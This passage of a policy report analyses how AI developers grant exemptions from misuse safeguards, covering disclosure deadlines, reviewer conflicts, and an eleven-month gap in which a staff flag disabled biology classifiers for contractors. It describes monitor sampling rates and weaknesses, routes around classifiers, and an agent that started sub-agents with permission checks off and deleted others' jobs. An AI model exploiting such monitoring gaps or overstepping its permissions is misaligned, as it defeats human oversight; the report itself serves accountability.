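Users still face restrictions where this table lists "None". OpenAI's program terms form part of a wider services agreement, and Anthropic's applicants accept further terms in its Verification Portal, so either company may impose duties in those terms. General bans also apply. A tester who gave an exploit to an extortionist would be helping with cyber abuse, which OpenAI forbids. But the program rules don't specify how long an honest tester should keep an exploit or whether to encrypt it.

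The duty to report problems has a similar gap. OpenAI's 24-hour rule for biology customers covers their program access and breaches of its terms, but doesn't mention outputs. If a thief copied a protocol from a laboratory's file server without touching its OpenAI account, the laboratory might not have to tell OpenAI.

Strict secrecy can also do harm, as Anthropic found with Project Glasswing. Its early agreements included confidentiality protections because partners wanted assurances before sharing sensitive findings and feared that attackers would target them. Anthropic confirmed in May that partners could share findings with other companies, regulators, open-source maintainers, the media or the public, subject to responsible-disclosure norms, according to The Star's *Anthropic to let partners share Mythos cybersecurity findings with others* (2026). American Banker's *Anthropic frees Mythos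 partners to share cyber findings* explains that this mattered to smaller banks because they were outside the program and relied on members such as JPMorgan to warn them about flaws in software they all used.

### One flaw from discovery to publication

In coordinated disclosure, the person who finds a flaw tells the software's maintainer privately, allows time for a fix and then publishes the details. The deadline gives the maintainer a reason to act, and the private period keeps the flaw from attackers who haven't found it themselves.

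Suppose Anthropic's staff use a Mythos model to find a serious flaw in an open-source library in January 2027. They first have to check that it is real. When Claude found a flaw in Firefox's JavaScript engine, one Anthropic researcher reproduced it on a separate virtual machine with the latest version of the browser, and two colleagues then checked it again. They sent Mozilla a description and a proposed patch that Claude had written. By the time they submitted that report, Claude had found fifty more inputs that crashed the browser.

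Anthropic now sends many findings to outside security firms, which reproduce the flaw, rate its severity and write the report. While the flaw is secret, Anthropic can publish a hash, a short code computed from the file containing the details. Nobody can feasibly reconstruct the file from the hash, but changing one character of the file would change the hash. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* explains how readers can later check the published details against the hash. This lets Anthropic prove what it had recorded without helping an attacker.

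OpenAI handles its own reports through a restricted-access mailing list, according to its *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025). Neither company's disclosure policy specifies where staff must keep the exploit itself or when they must delete it.

Now suppose Anthropic reports the flaw on 11 January. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets these targets for reports from 1 January 2027:

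- If the maintainer hasn't replied by 26 January, Anthropic tries to bring in an outside coordinator.
- If there is still no patch on 10 February, 30 days after the report, Anthropic shares details publicly. A maintainer who is making progress can ask for 14 more days. The limit for less serious flaws is 45 days.
- If attackers are already using the flaw, the deadline is 18 January, with a possible extension of a week.

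If the maintainer releases a patch on 1 February, Anthropic can announce the flaw then but would generally hold back the full technical details until 3 March. This delay doesn't fully protect users who are slow to install the patch, because attackers can compare the old and new code to work out what was fixed. But it leaves attackers with more work than an immediate write-up would.

The deadline for earlier reports was 90 days, which would have given this maintainer until 11 April. Anthropic probably shortened it because other people with capable models can find the same flaw. But maintainers are already struggling to keep up. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic had reported 5,087 findings and knew of patches for only 629, about 12%. Some of the other 4,458 may be false alarms, since Anthropic sent most of its reports without outside review. Anthropic promises to agree on a manageable pace with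 maintainers before sending them large batches, but a slower pace leaves Anthropic holding more unreported flaws.

In June, the security company VulnCheck reported that Anthropic had left ten findings undisclosed past the 90-day deadline, and complained that Anthropic's disclosure policy contradicted itself. OpenAI sets no deadlines. It usually publishes only with the maintainer's consent, but may publish without it if attackers are using the flaw or the maintainer doesn't respond. This puts less pressure on volunteer maintainers, but users may wait longer to learn that they are at risk.

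These policies cover flaws that the developers find themselves. Anthropic's 30-day deadline wouldn't apply to a flaw that a customer with Red Team Access found, and the customer could follow the maintainer's disclosure rules or a bug-bounty program's. A tester working for a client may also need the client's permission to report the flaw to the software's maker.

### How Anthropic disclosed the HAWK attack

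HAWK was a method for making digital signatures that even a quantum computer shouldn't be able to forge. It was a candidate in a competition run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and nobody relied on it yet. In 2026 an Anthropic researcher used Claude Mythos Preview to find a faster attack on HAWK. Finding it took about 60 hours and $100,000 in usage costs.

HAWK hides its secret key in a lattice, a regular grid of points in hundreds of dimensions. Daniël van Gent and Ludo Pulles had already shown that an extra symmetry in this lattice would make the key easier to recover, and Claude found one that worked. In *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1*, Straznickas and Weis estimate that this symmetry cut the number of operations needed to break HAWK-512, a version meant for real use, from 2<sup>150</sup> to 2<sup>108</sup>, which is still far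 too many for any computer. But they recovered keys for HAWK-256, a smaller version that the designers had published as a target for attackers.

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) gives the order in which people learned of the attack on HAWK. Anthropic told HAWK's designers in June, and they reviewed the work. It also gave advance copies to US government and industry partners, but did not publish the date or name the recipients. On 28 July it released the paper and posted the result to NIST's public mailing list. HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme the next day because the obvious repairs would have made it too inefficient to compete.

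Anthropic withheld very little about HAWK. According to The Hacker News (2026), the released code works only on HAWK-256 and rejects larger keys. This limit wouldn't stop an expert, because the paper explains the method for every key size, though Straznickas and Weis hadn't attempted HAWK-512 themselves. Anthropic held back details of some other attacks, including one that breaks a weakened form of the LEA cipher in under an hour. It wanted to understand those results better first, and didn't cite danger as the reason.

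A longer delay would probably have achieved little, because other researchers were close behind. Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) reports that a human reached similar results later that week, and van Gent thought only "one modest step" had been missing from the earlier work. *AI CRYPTANALYSIS / POST-QUANTUM STANDARDS* (Qtonic Quantum Research Team, 2026), a security vendor's summary of the mailing-list discussion, describes a weaker attack that someone had drafted with GPT-5.6 by 17 July.

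HAWK was an easy case because its designers could withdraw it. If a model broke a cipher that banks and browsers already used, telling the designers wouldn't protect anyone until millions of systems had switched to another cipher. A 30-day deadline would be far too short for that, but it would be hard to keep the flaw secret for years. Anthropic asked what researchers should do in that situation but did not answer the question.

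### Rules for biological results

Biology has older rules for dangerous findings. The US government's 2024 policy on dual-use research covers federally funded experiments that could, for example, make a listed pathogen more transmissible or resistant to vaccines. The scientist's institution reviews such work and agrees on a plan to reduce the risk, which can include how to communicate the results. President Trump ordered the policy revised or replaced in May 2025, the day before it took effect, so its requirements may have changed since.

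Journals can also ask for a security review before they publish. In 2011 two teams made H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets. A US advisory board first recommended that the journals leave out the methods, then supported publication of revised papers in 2012. The Dutch government required one team to obtain an export licence before sending its paper to *Science*.

Export controls cover some technical information as well as physical goods. Under US rules, a scientist may need a licence to send a foreign colleague certain instructions for producing a listed pathogen or toxin, and sharing them with a foreign national inside the United States can count as an export. But the main rules exempt published information and most basic research that scientists intend to publish, so a protocol that needs a licence while it is private may no longer need one after it is published. The US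 controls on hacking tools similarly exempt technical information that people share to disclose a vulnerability or respond to an attack.

A design that exists only on a computer can escape all of these checks. Suppose a privately funded start-up uses a model to design a toxic protein unlike any on the government's lists. The 2024 policy doesn't require a review, because the start-up has no federal money and has done no experiment. Even for funded institutions, the policy only encourages oversight of purely computational work. No editor sees the design unless the start-up submits a paper. Export rules might cover the design if it is close enough to a listed toxin, but a new protein may not be.

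A team led by Microsoft researchers used AI tools to redesign known toxins on a computer, and found that DNA-synthesis firms' screening software missed many of the new sequences. Following a practice from software security, the team warned the firms privately and helped them improve the software before publishing in *Science* in October 2025. It left the most sensitive data with IBBIS, a biosecurity organisation that vets anyone who asks for the data. The approach worked because a small number of firms could fix the weakness, which is rarely possible in biology.

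### Stored transcripts as a second hazard

Developers usually have copies of hazardous outputs because they keep exempt users' conversations to look for misuse. Suppose a red team has 75 members, the most Anthropic allows, and each member gets one working exploit a week. With 30-day retention, Anthropic would hold about 320 of the team's exploits at any time, along with details of the systems they work on. A thief who broke into this store could take many customers' work at once without passing any vetting.

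Transcripts can also reveal more than the finished result. With its cryptography papers, Anthropic published Claude's reasoning from a session in which it found a way to speed up an attack on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. In the transcript, Claude reviews earlier attempts and rejects several ideas before finding the right one. Publishing this was safe because the attack is impractical. But a similar transcript of work on a pathogen could reveal which approaches fail and why, details that a finished protocol often omits.

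Deleting transcripts sooner would leave less to steal but also destroy evidence. If Anthropic kept the red team's conversations for only seven days, it would hold about 75 exploits instead of 320. But the records of what a thief did with a stolen key would often be gone before the customer noticed the theft. Some disclosures take longer than even a 30-day retention period. A maintainer who asks in March how a tester triggered a flaw in January must rely on the tester's own copy, so requiring users to delete hazardous outputs quickly could delay the patch.

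Customer-held storage, which both companies have been developing, replaces one large collection with many smaller ones. A thief who breaks into one customer's storage gets only that customer's work, but some customers will protect their storage less well than Anthropic or OpenAI would. A dishonest customer could also alter the record. A developer could detect this by keeping a hash of each conversation, as Anthropic does with unpublished flaws, and checking the customer's copy against it during an investigation. The developer couldn't use the hash to recover a transcript that the customer had deleted.

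## Who approves exemptions and what interests they have

Many of the decisions described so far require judgement, such as whether a redacted test report looks genuine or whether a laboratory's plans fit its mission. Anthropic and OpenAI rarely tell applicants who decides. Both companies earn money from the customers they approve, and the US government now takes part in some decisions.

### Who decides

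These are the decision-makers that the companies' published rules disclose, as of early December 2026 unless the table gives another date:

| Decision | Who makes it |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's Defense and Red Team Access | Anthropic; no team or officer named |
| Anthropic's Specialized Access | Anthropic, with the US government; no agency or officer named |
| Exemptions from Anthropic's biology classifiers, May 2025 | Anthropic, by manual vetting; no approver named |
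| Exemptions for Anthropic's own staff, July 2026 | No approver named in the main text of its Responsible Scaling Policy |
| OpenAI's Daybreak Blue and Red | OpenAI; no team or officer named on its Daybreak help pages |
| Which of an approved customer's employees get access | Usually the customer's administrator |

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the Responsible Scaling Policy, has the clearest authority of any employee over the company's safeguards. Under version 3.4, the officer reviews major contracts for consistency with the policy and makes judgement calls about what the policy means. A contract that gave a large drug company a model without biology classifiers might reach the officer. A three-person testing firm's application for a cyber exemption almost certainly wouldn't, because it isn't a major contract and the policy's trusted-user commitment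 doesn't cover cyber exemptions.

In May 2025, Anthropic also expected the officer to reconsider its safeguards before the company offered "a significantly new form of access" that might make them harder to enforce. A new exemption program might have counted as one, but adding a customer to an existing program probably wouldn't have.

Executives and the board deal with the total risk. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve each Risk Report, then send it to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The Trust's members have no financial stake in Anthropic and help choose its directors. The board and the Trust must also approve the report if Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the risk from other companies' models. The policy doesn't give them a role in choosing individual customers.

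At OpenAI, organisations mostly deal with account teams, the staff who look after business customers. OpenAI tells organisations to ask these teams whether they are eligible and whether their access is ready. The account teams therefore know the outcome of a review, but they may not decide it. OpenAI says some individuals may have Daybreak Red "as an exception", although individuals can't apply for it. It doesn't explain who grants these exceptions or why.

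Less is public about exemptions for staff. Anthropic's policy recommends that once AI can automate research or dramatically speed it up, every frontier developer should restrict the ability of its employees, "up to and including the company's CEO", to get around an internal usage policy. Anthropic doesn't promise to follow this recommendation unconditionally. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the company is building controls to stop employees from accidentally running AI agents with weaker safeguards. Someone still has to decide when an employee may weaken the safeguards on purpose.

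### Discretion over applicants

In October 2024, Anthropic planned to judge potential partners by their overall trustworthiness and whether their use of the model was beneficial. For Daybreak, OpenAI also considers how much an applicant could strengthen the wider cybersecurity ecosystem. An honest applicant with a harmless project could therefore fail to get access because it wouldn't help enough other people.

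If every exemption adds some risk, there is a good argument that OpenAI should prefer applicants whose work protects the most people, such as the maintainer of a library that thousands of companies use. But nobody, including an applicant who disagrees with a decision, can easily show that OpenAI has applied this preference wrongly, because there is no published standard to cite.

OpenAI gives its support staff much less discretion, since they can't override a verification decision. This protects against impostors who try to persuade support staff to give them access, and against salespeople who ask colleagues in support for a favour. But OpenAI doesn't say who can correct a wrong decision, even when the mistake is its own, as it was when some users lost Daybreak Blue.

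### Revenue and reputation

Approving a customer often leads directly to a sale. Anthropic offers Red Team Access only to organisations on its Enterprise plan or its API. If an approved customer wants to use Mythos through a cloud provider and is already under contract to spend money with Anthropic, Anthropic's account team sends it a form, and the customer then accepts a private offer in the provider's marketplace.

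The developer keeps the revenue from an exemption, while other people suffer most of the harm if someone abuses it. Suppose a customer would bring the developer $200,000 of profit a year, with a one-in-a-thousand chance each year that someone misuses the exemption and causes $1 billion of damage. The expected damage is $1 million a year, so the exemption is worth granting only if the customer's work is worth at least another $800,000 a year to the customer and everyone else. But if lawsuits and lost business would cost the developer only a tenth of the damage, its own expected loss is $100,000 a year, and it would gain by approving the customer even if the work were worth nothing to anyone else.

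Developers can reply that a scandal would cost them far more than that. In this example, refusing the customer becomes more profitable once the developer bears more than a fifth of the damage, and a company whose model helped cause a disaster might well lose that much business. However, fear of a scandal protects the public only when people can trace the misuse to the developer, and the victim of a break-in usually can't tell which model wrote the exploit, or whether a model wrote it.

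OpenAI also says that a contract or purchase alone doesn't guarantee access to Daybreak, which leaves open whether being a large customer helps. Anthropic has shown that it will sometimes give up sales for safety, since it blocked almost all biology requests on Fable 5 knowing that this would frustrate paying scientists. But that decision covered a whole product, and a reviewer may find it harder to refuse one valuable customer whose account manager is waiting for an answer.

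Approved firms have their own reasons to value the exemption. Cycode, which sells software for finding and fixing security flaws, announced that it had gained "verified access to the full dual-use capabilities of Claude" under the single-level program that Anthropic ran before October 2026. Cycode described the approval as strengthening its whole platform and as a step towards giving defenders the same AI capabilities as attackers.

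Announcements like this also advertise Anthropic's model, so both companies benefit when the approval becomes public, and both would be embarrassed if Anthropic later withdrew it. A reviewer who has doubts about a well-publicised member may therefore be tempted to wait for stronger evidence than the rules require before acting.

### Competitors, critics and colleagues

OpenAI sells security software and also decides which security companies get its less restricted models. Its Daybreak plugin for Codex scans code, investigates findings from the customer's other security tools and prepares patches, much as Cycode's products do. If a firm like Cycode applied for Daybreak, it would be asking a competitor for help. OpenAI might also ask it to describe its cybersecurity capabilities and planned work, which a competitor would like to know.

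OpenAI has reasons to treat such firms well, since they pay for its models and can join its partner program. But it could favour firms that build on its models over those that compete with its plugin, even without intending to. For example, a reviewer who works on Daybreak may sincerely believe that OpenAI's own product does more for the cybersecurity ecosystem.

Critics are in a similar position, since a researcher who publishes embarrassing findings about a developer's safeguards may need an exemption from the same developer for the next study. The researcher might tone down the findings to be safe, even if no reviewer would hold them against the researcher. Neither company's cyber program page gives figures on refusals or the reasons for them, so outsiders would struggle to detect unfair treatment of critics or competitors.

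At an AI developer, a researcher's manager is often the person who best understands why the researcher needs an unrestricted model, but the manager also wants the research finished. The manager may underestimate the risk in good faith, because the researcher is a trusted colleague and the deadline is close.

Anthropic's employees can report suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy anonymously, and they can choose to send the report to an executive who doesn't answer to the Responsible Scaling Officer. Anthropic promises to investigate each report promptly and to update the board every quarter. But the policy doesn't specify who may approve a staff exemption, so a manager who approves one for their own team might not breach the policy.

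Despite these conflicts, developers have a strong claim to a large role in approving exemptions, because they hold most of the evidence. They can see an applicant's past requests, whether the account has tried jailbreaks, and how criminals have abused similar accounts. An outside reviewer would start with little more than the application form. Developers could share some of their evidence with the reviewer, although customers might object to a third party reading about their work.

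### The US government's part

Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access together with the US government. Its program page doesn't identify the agency, describe what the agency checks or say whether it can veto an applicant. Officials could add a lot to the review, since they may know whether a company really operates part of a power grid and whether its owners have links to a hostile state. But a European red team that wants to use Specialized Access to test a European power grid also has to go through a review involving the US government, even if its own government has authorised the test.

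The government is a potential customer as well as a reviewer, because its red teams can apply for Red Team Access. Some government agencies also use software flaws for spying, and they might prefer that fewer outsiders have the tools to find and report those flaws.

Its wider role comes from an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. The order sets up a voluntary partnership in which the government, AI developers and operators of critical infrastructure find and fix software vulnerabilities. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) described the order as a marked change from Trump's largely hands-off approach to AI.

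The order works in stages. According to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, agencies must create a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities and decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* explains that officials had until 1 August to design a framework for developers who choose to take part. A developer can then:

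- ask the government whether a model it is developing counts as a covered frontier model
- give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners
- work with the government to choose those partners

The order concerns early access, not exemptions. But if a developer granted both together, as Anthropic did at first with Project Glasswing, officials who helped choose the partners would also help decide who gets an exemption.

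### Does this amount to licensing?

The order states that nothing in the relevant section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", so a developer can decline to take part and still release its model without the government's permission.

An article on Mondaq, a website that republishes law firms' commentary, argued that taking part might still be "closer to de facto mandatory" because a developer that declined could face national-security scrutiny and damage to its reputation. It also noted that the 30-day window had replaced an earlier government plan for a 90-day review.

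This argument grew stronger on 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, when the government used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. This led Anthropic to withdraw both models for everyone until 1 July. The order's disclaimer offered no protection, because it only limits how people may interpret that section and doesn't restrict the government's other legal powers.

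After that, developers deciding whether to join the voluntary framework had to consider that the government could force a model off the market for weeks. If joining and cooperating makes this less likely, officials would have much of the influence that a licence would give them. They could use it to object to a trusted partner, or to ask for one the developer wouldn't have chosen.

The comparison with licensing has limits. The export controls targeted foreign users, and Anthropic could have kept serving Americans if it had been able to identify them. Developers also don't have to wait for approval before each release, as they would under a licence. But a formal licence would usually come with published criteria, a deadline and a way to challenge a refusal, all of which informal pressure lacks. Because the government's capability tests are classified, developers may not know in advance which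 models will attract its attention. Outsiders would also find it harder than under a formal licence to learn whether officials had influenced the choice of a particular customer.

### Keeping sales staff out of reviews

The easiest way to reduce the conflict of interest over revenue is to keep sales staff out of the decision. A developer could hide the value of each contract from its reviewers and avoid tying their pay to how many applicants they approve.

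Account teams would have no vote, but they could still pass on facts about a customer, which may be useful. In 2025, Anthropic granted biology exemptions only to organisations with which it had an established relationship, and the staff who manage such a relationship will often know if something about the customer has changed. The main weakness of this arrangement is that the chief executive remains responsible for both safety and revenue, and so could still give a very large customer special treatment.

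### Two-person approval

Requiring a second person's approval would make it harder for one biased or careless reviewer to grant an exemption. Anthropic already requires two people to authorise access to model weights, and in 2024 it also planned to make that access temporary, require a justification for it and grant as few permissions as possible. It could apply the same conditions to staff exemptions.

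Requiring a second reviewer's approval would also mean rejecting more honest applicants. Suppose that in the earlier example of 10,000 applicants, the second reviewer has the same error rates as the first and makes mistakes independently. The expected number of malicious applicants approved falls from 4 to 0.8, but the number of legitimate applicants wrongly rejected rises from 998 to about 1,896. In practice, the second reviewer would catch fewer malicious applicants than this, because both reviewers might believe the same forged reference.

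For staff exemptions, the second approver should come from outside the team and have no stake in the research. Two-person approval works only if someone requests the exemption. It wouldn't have stopped the software setting that turned off Anthropic's biology classifiers for contractors, because nobody had submitted that exemption for approval.

### Independent appeals

An independent appeal would help legitimate applicants whom reviewers wrongly reject. The person hearing the appeal should not have taken part in the original decision and should be able to see the evidence behind it. OpenAI may have good reason not to explain its checks to applicants, but it could explain them to someone who promised to keep them secret.

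Appeals can't correct wrongful approvals, because an impostor who has been approved won't appeal. If reviewers learn that their refusals may be overturned but nobody will re-examine their approvals, they may start to approve doubtful applicants. A developer that introduces appeals should therefore also check a sample of its approvals.

### Outside audits

An outside auditor could do this checking and look for favouritism. For example, the auditor could take a few hundred past applications, remove the applicants' names and the value of their contracts, and ask other experts to decide them again. If the experts rejected many of the large customers that the developer had approved, but few of the small ones, that would be evidence of bias.

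About once a year, Anthropic commissions an outside review of whether it followed the main procedures in its Responsible Scaling Policy. This is one of two kinds of outside review that it could extend to exemptions. The review doesn't cover results, so a reviewer could find that Anthropic had followed its procedures even if it had approved the wrong people for exemptions.

The other kind covers Risk Reports. Anthropic must have a report reviewed if it covers a model that can automate or dramatically speed up AI research and the public version leaves out important information. The Long-Term Benefit Trust has also been able to request a review since April 2026. It had not done so by August, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026).

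The organisation that carries out these reviews can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, and neither can the individual reviewers or their superiors. The reviewers and their superiors also can't be relatives, partners or housemates of anyone who works there. Anthropic's policy sets no such rules for the employees who approve exemptions, some of whom may own shares in the company.

Auditors would find mistakes only after the customer had been using the exemption, perhaps for months. They would also need a wider remit than the Responsible Scaling Policy gives them, because most published exemptions are for cybersecurity.

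### A committee with outside members

A committee could include outsiders in the decision before the developer grants an exemption. The biosafety committees at US research institutions, which include outside members, are a possible model. The committee could combine the developer's safeguards staff with independent security experts and biologists. Members with an interest in an application could recuse themselves.

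Biosafety committees have a conflict of interest too, because the institution that appoints their members also wants the grant money the research brings in. An AI developer that appointed its own committee could likewise choose people who rarely object. A committee shared by several developers would depend less on any one of them, and it could recognise an applicant who had already lost access elsewhere. But an honest applicant it wrongly rejected would have no other developer to turn to, so the committee would need a good appeals process. Competing developers would also have to trust it with information about their customers.

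Anthropic's own policy suggests that the best way to apply its safety recommendations across the industry is probably for third parties to judge whether developers' safety arguments are adequate. That proposal concerns a developer's overall case for safety, but the same reasoning gives some support to outside decisions on exemptions, where the developer also judges its own work.

A committee would be too slow for most applications. If it met once a month, it couldn't keep to Anthropic's two-day target for Defense Access, and a company dealing with an attack couldn't wait for the next meeting. It would be better suited to the strongest biology models, long-running exemptions for a developer's own staff, and Specialized Access, for which Anthropic sets no target time.

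## Exemptions for developers' staff, contractors and evaluators

Some of Anthropic's employees, the contractors who help train its models and its outside evaluators have used its strongest models with fewer safeguards than most customers get. These groups don't apply through Red Team Access, which requires security firms to submit documents, wait for a decision and let Anthropic keep their conversations.

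Much of the public evidence about these exemptions comes from Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August. The Next Web observed at the time that no rival had published anything comparable about its own safeguards. Anthropic's report isn't evidence that OpenAI or Google DeepMind handles staff exemptions in the same way, or any better. OpenAI's researchers used GPT-5.6-Cyber, a permissive model, to find flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, but that result doesn't show who approved their access or whether it had an end date.

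### Employees in Anthropic's policies

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy (2023) made the involvement of Anthropic staff one of the conditions for switching off misuse detection. This was reasonable because employees could learn little that was dangerous from the models of the time.

In October 2024 Anthropic published non-binding plans for its ASL-3 protections. In the security plans, it now treated employees as a possible threat. It planned "granular, per-role permission sets to govern employee access to sensitive assets", such as training techniques, and a program to encourage staff to report insider risks. Its plans for relaxing classifiers were about outside partners, and the plans included no similar permission rule for employees who wanted answers that the classifiers block.

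Anthropic then narrowed the range of insider threats covered by its ASL-3 security standard. The standard had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", but version 2.2 of the policy, effective 14 May 2025, excluded all sophisticated insiders and all those working for a state. The standard protects model weights from theft, so it doesn't determine how Anthropic should treat an employee who abuses an exemption, but it does show that Anthropic didn't expect to stop a capable insider.

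The current policy's recommendation on restricting employees, described earlier, applies only to companies whose AI can automate research or dramatically speed it up. The main text doesn't set conditions for an ordinary staff exemption.

### How staff exemptions seem to work

The best evidence of how Anthropic exempted its staff is a software flag, a label that controls how its systems handle a piece of traffic. According to The Next Web, Anthropic intended this flag only for internal use. The flag stopped the biology classifiers from blocking anything and the systems from recording what the classifiers would have caught.

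If the flag worked as intended on staff traffic, employees got their exemption automatically, without having to name a purpose or an end date, and left no classifier record. This is an inference from the design, and Anthropic may have limited the flag to certain teams or checked on staff in other ways.

One other check is software that reads staff traffic after the fact. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary written for security professionals, lists how much of the traffic this software reads:

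| Staff traffic | What the monitor reads | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Answers with extended thinking (a written reasoning step) from common agent software | Answer only | All |
| Other answers with extended thinking and signs of tool use | Answer only | 5% |
| Potentially consequential actions by common coding agents | Request and answer | 25% |
| Other API traffic with signs of tool use | Request and answer | 0.2% |
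| Everything else | Request and answer | 0.02%, inconsistently |

Anthropic concentrates its monitoring on agents because they can act, while a chat only produces text, but text is the first thing a weapon-maker needs. The monitor reads only 0.02% of exchanges in ordinary chats without tools or extended thinking. If an employee asked 50 dangerous biology questions in such a chat, there would be about a 1% chance that the monitor would read any of them.

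Monitoring might not raise an alarm when an employee misuses a model. thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), a long newsletter commentary, lists the behaviors the monitors check for. Nearly all of them involve an AI acting against people's wishes, such as by deceiving the user, sabotaging a task, weakening security or hiding from oversight. If an employee asked for help with a toxin and got it, that wouldn't fit any of these, because the model would be doing as asked. Anthropic's Risk Report also has a section on other forms of monitoring, which may cover human misuse better.

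People review only about 50 sequences of agent activity a week, which a second layer of software selects by filtering the monitors' alerts. This filter cuts false alarms by a factor of about 185, but thezvi points out that in two cases it also discarded most of the real problems. A staff member from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking the system in February and March 2026 and found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has since fixed. Anthropic already knew of worse weaknesses, including simple ways to switch the monitoring off, and left them out of the public report.

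Some employees weren't monitored. In one case that ai.rud.is describes, an Anthropic employee whose AI use was neither logged nor monitored gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Because of outdated instructions, the agent started other agents with their permission checks turned off. One of these deleted many of other people's jobs, which is how Anthropic found out. The company believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no record to confirm this.

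The case matters for exemptions even though it involved permission checks rather than misuse classifiers and nobody was trying to do harm. An employee who wanted to misuse a model from that account would have left just as little evidence, and would have been careful not to delete anything.

Anthropic has been closing these gaps and now has controls that would very likely have stopped the agent from skipping its permission checks. In a separate account of its security work, Anthropic reports extending its monitoring to most other staff use of frontier agents. It also aims for what it calls an "eyes on everything" state, in which it would log all critical AI development and use AI to search the logs for worrying behaviour by people and models.

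### Eleven months without biology classifiers

Developers pay people to talk to their models and judge the answers, then use those judgements in training. Anthropic recruits many of these people through outside vendors, and they work on its human-feedback platforms. Most could hold open-ended conversations with the models, though some only rated a fixed set of answers.

In May 2025 Anthropic released its first model with blocking classifiers for biological weapons. From then until April 2026, the classifiers didn't run on any traffic from the human-feedback platforms, because that traffic carried a flag intended for Anthropic's own staff. Nobody appears to have decided to exempt the contractors on these platforms. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated around 133 million exchanges.

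During the same months, Anthropic was publicly relying on vetting and monitoring to prevent abuse of exemptions. Those precautions may have worked well for the organisations that applied for exemptions, but the much larger group on the feedback platforms had not been vetted this way.

The fault was harder to notice because one flag controlled both blocking and logging. Flagged traffic "was not recorded or propagated to any review mechanisms", according to the Risk Report, as quoted by The Next Web. The conversations themselves were kept, but someone needed a reason to go back and read them.

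#### Who the contractors were

The vendors had screened these people, not Anthropic. Anthropic concedes that many vendors "did not have screening processes capable of stopping even CB-1 threat actors". CB-1 seems to refer to the first of Anthropic's two chemical and biological threat models, which covers known rather than new weapons. Anthropic adds in a footnote that before April 2026 a malicious person could probably have got a job at one of its vendors, and that a red-teaming role would have given them what they needed.

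That route would have been easier and safer than developing a jailbreak, which took the most successful contestants in Anthropic's public contest an estimated 33 hours or more. A contractor could have asked directly while being paid, and a real attempt at misuse would have looked like good work because red-teamers are supposed to request dangerous things.

Nobody knows how many of the 50,000 meant harm, and the number may well be zero. If one in 10,000 did, the rate assumed for ordinary users in the earlier illustration, five malicious people had the exemption. That is more than the four who got through vetting in that illustration, even though the assumed share of malicious people is much lower among contractors than among the program's applicants.

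#### What the retrospective review found

After discovering the gap, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 read every message that people had sent during those eleven months, with instructions to flag harmful biological content. It rated 1,197 transcripts as high risk:

| Source of the flagged transcripts | Number | How many staff read, according to The Next Web |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own teams, on the same infrastructure | 757 | Not stated |
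| Deliberate red-teaming exercises | 378 | 30, chosen at random |
| Everyone else | 62 | All |

Staff found no clearly concerning misuse in the 92 transcripts they read, though a few conversations were potentially dual-use. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

The review is fairly good evidence against sustained, open misuse. If a contractor had ten dangerous conversations and Sonnet 5 had an independent 50% chance of missing each one, it would still have had a 99.9% chance of flagging at least one. Anthropic assumes a non-expert needs dozens of answers, which would have given the model even more chances to flag the misuse.

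But Sonnet 5's mistakes might not have been independent, because a contractor who found one disguise that worked, such as presenting each question as vaccine research, could have used it every time. Neither The Next Web nor ai.rud.is reports how often Sonnet 5 misses disguised requests. ai.rud.is describes the material as "retained transcripts", and a review can't cover any that Anthropic no longer had.

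The review of red-teaming transcripts is a bigger weakness. Anthropic identified red-teaming as the job a malicious person would want, yet its staff read only 30 of those 378 transcripts. If 34 of them had been real misuse, a random sample of 30 would have missed them all about one time in 20. A few people could have read the other 348 in perhaps a week. That might not have settled whether any were misuse, since a reader can't easily tell a sincere request for a weapon from an assigned one. Anthropic could also have compared each transcript with the contractor's assignment, to see whether anyone kept asking about one pathogen after the exercise had moved on.

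The length of the conversations also offers limited reassurance. Each contractor had about 2,660 exchanges on average, so someone who needed dozens of answers could have spread them over many short conversations. Grouping the flagged and near-flagged material by person would be a better test. Anthropic may have done this, but The Next Web describes the results only by transcript.

The 757 transcripts from Anthropic's own teams presumably came mostly from people testing the models. If so, setting them aside was efficient, but it also meant trusting employees without the review that contractors received.

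#### The correction to February's assessment

Anthropic published its first Risk Report in February 2026, while the classifiers were still off. It now admits that it "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface" in that report. It has since raised its assessment of the risk its models posed in February from "very low" to "low".

The correction of only one step, for a fault that affected 133 million exchanges, reflects Anthropic's view that little or no misuse occurred. The review supports that view, within the limits described above. The fault also leads Anthropic to believe there is an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". thezvi thinks this is the right thing to worry about. He adds that if someone told him they had got around the classifiers, he would think it quite likely that they had found a route without classifiers rather than a jailbreak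 that beat them.

Red-teamers usually attack a classifier that they know is running. To find this fault, someone would have had to check that it was running at all. A developer could choose a harmless test phrase that the classifier always blocks, send it through every route into the model each day, and confirm both the block and the log entry. Such a test would have exposed the problem on the first day.

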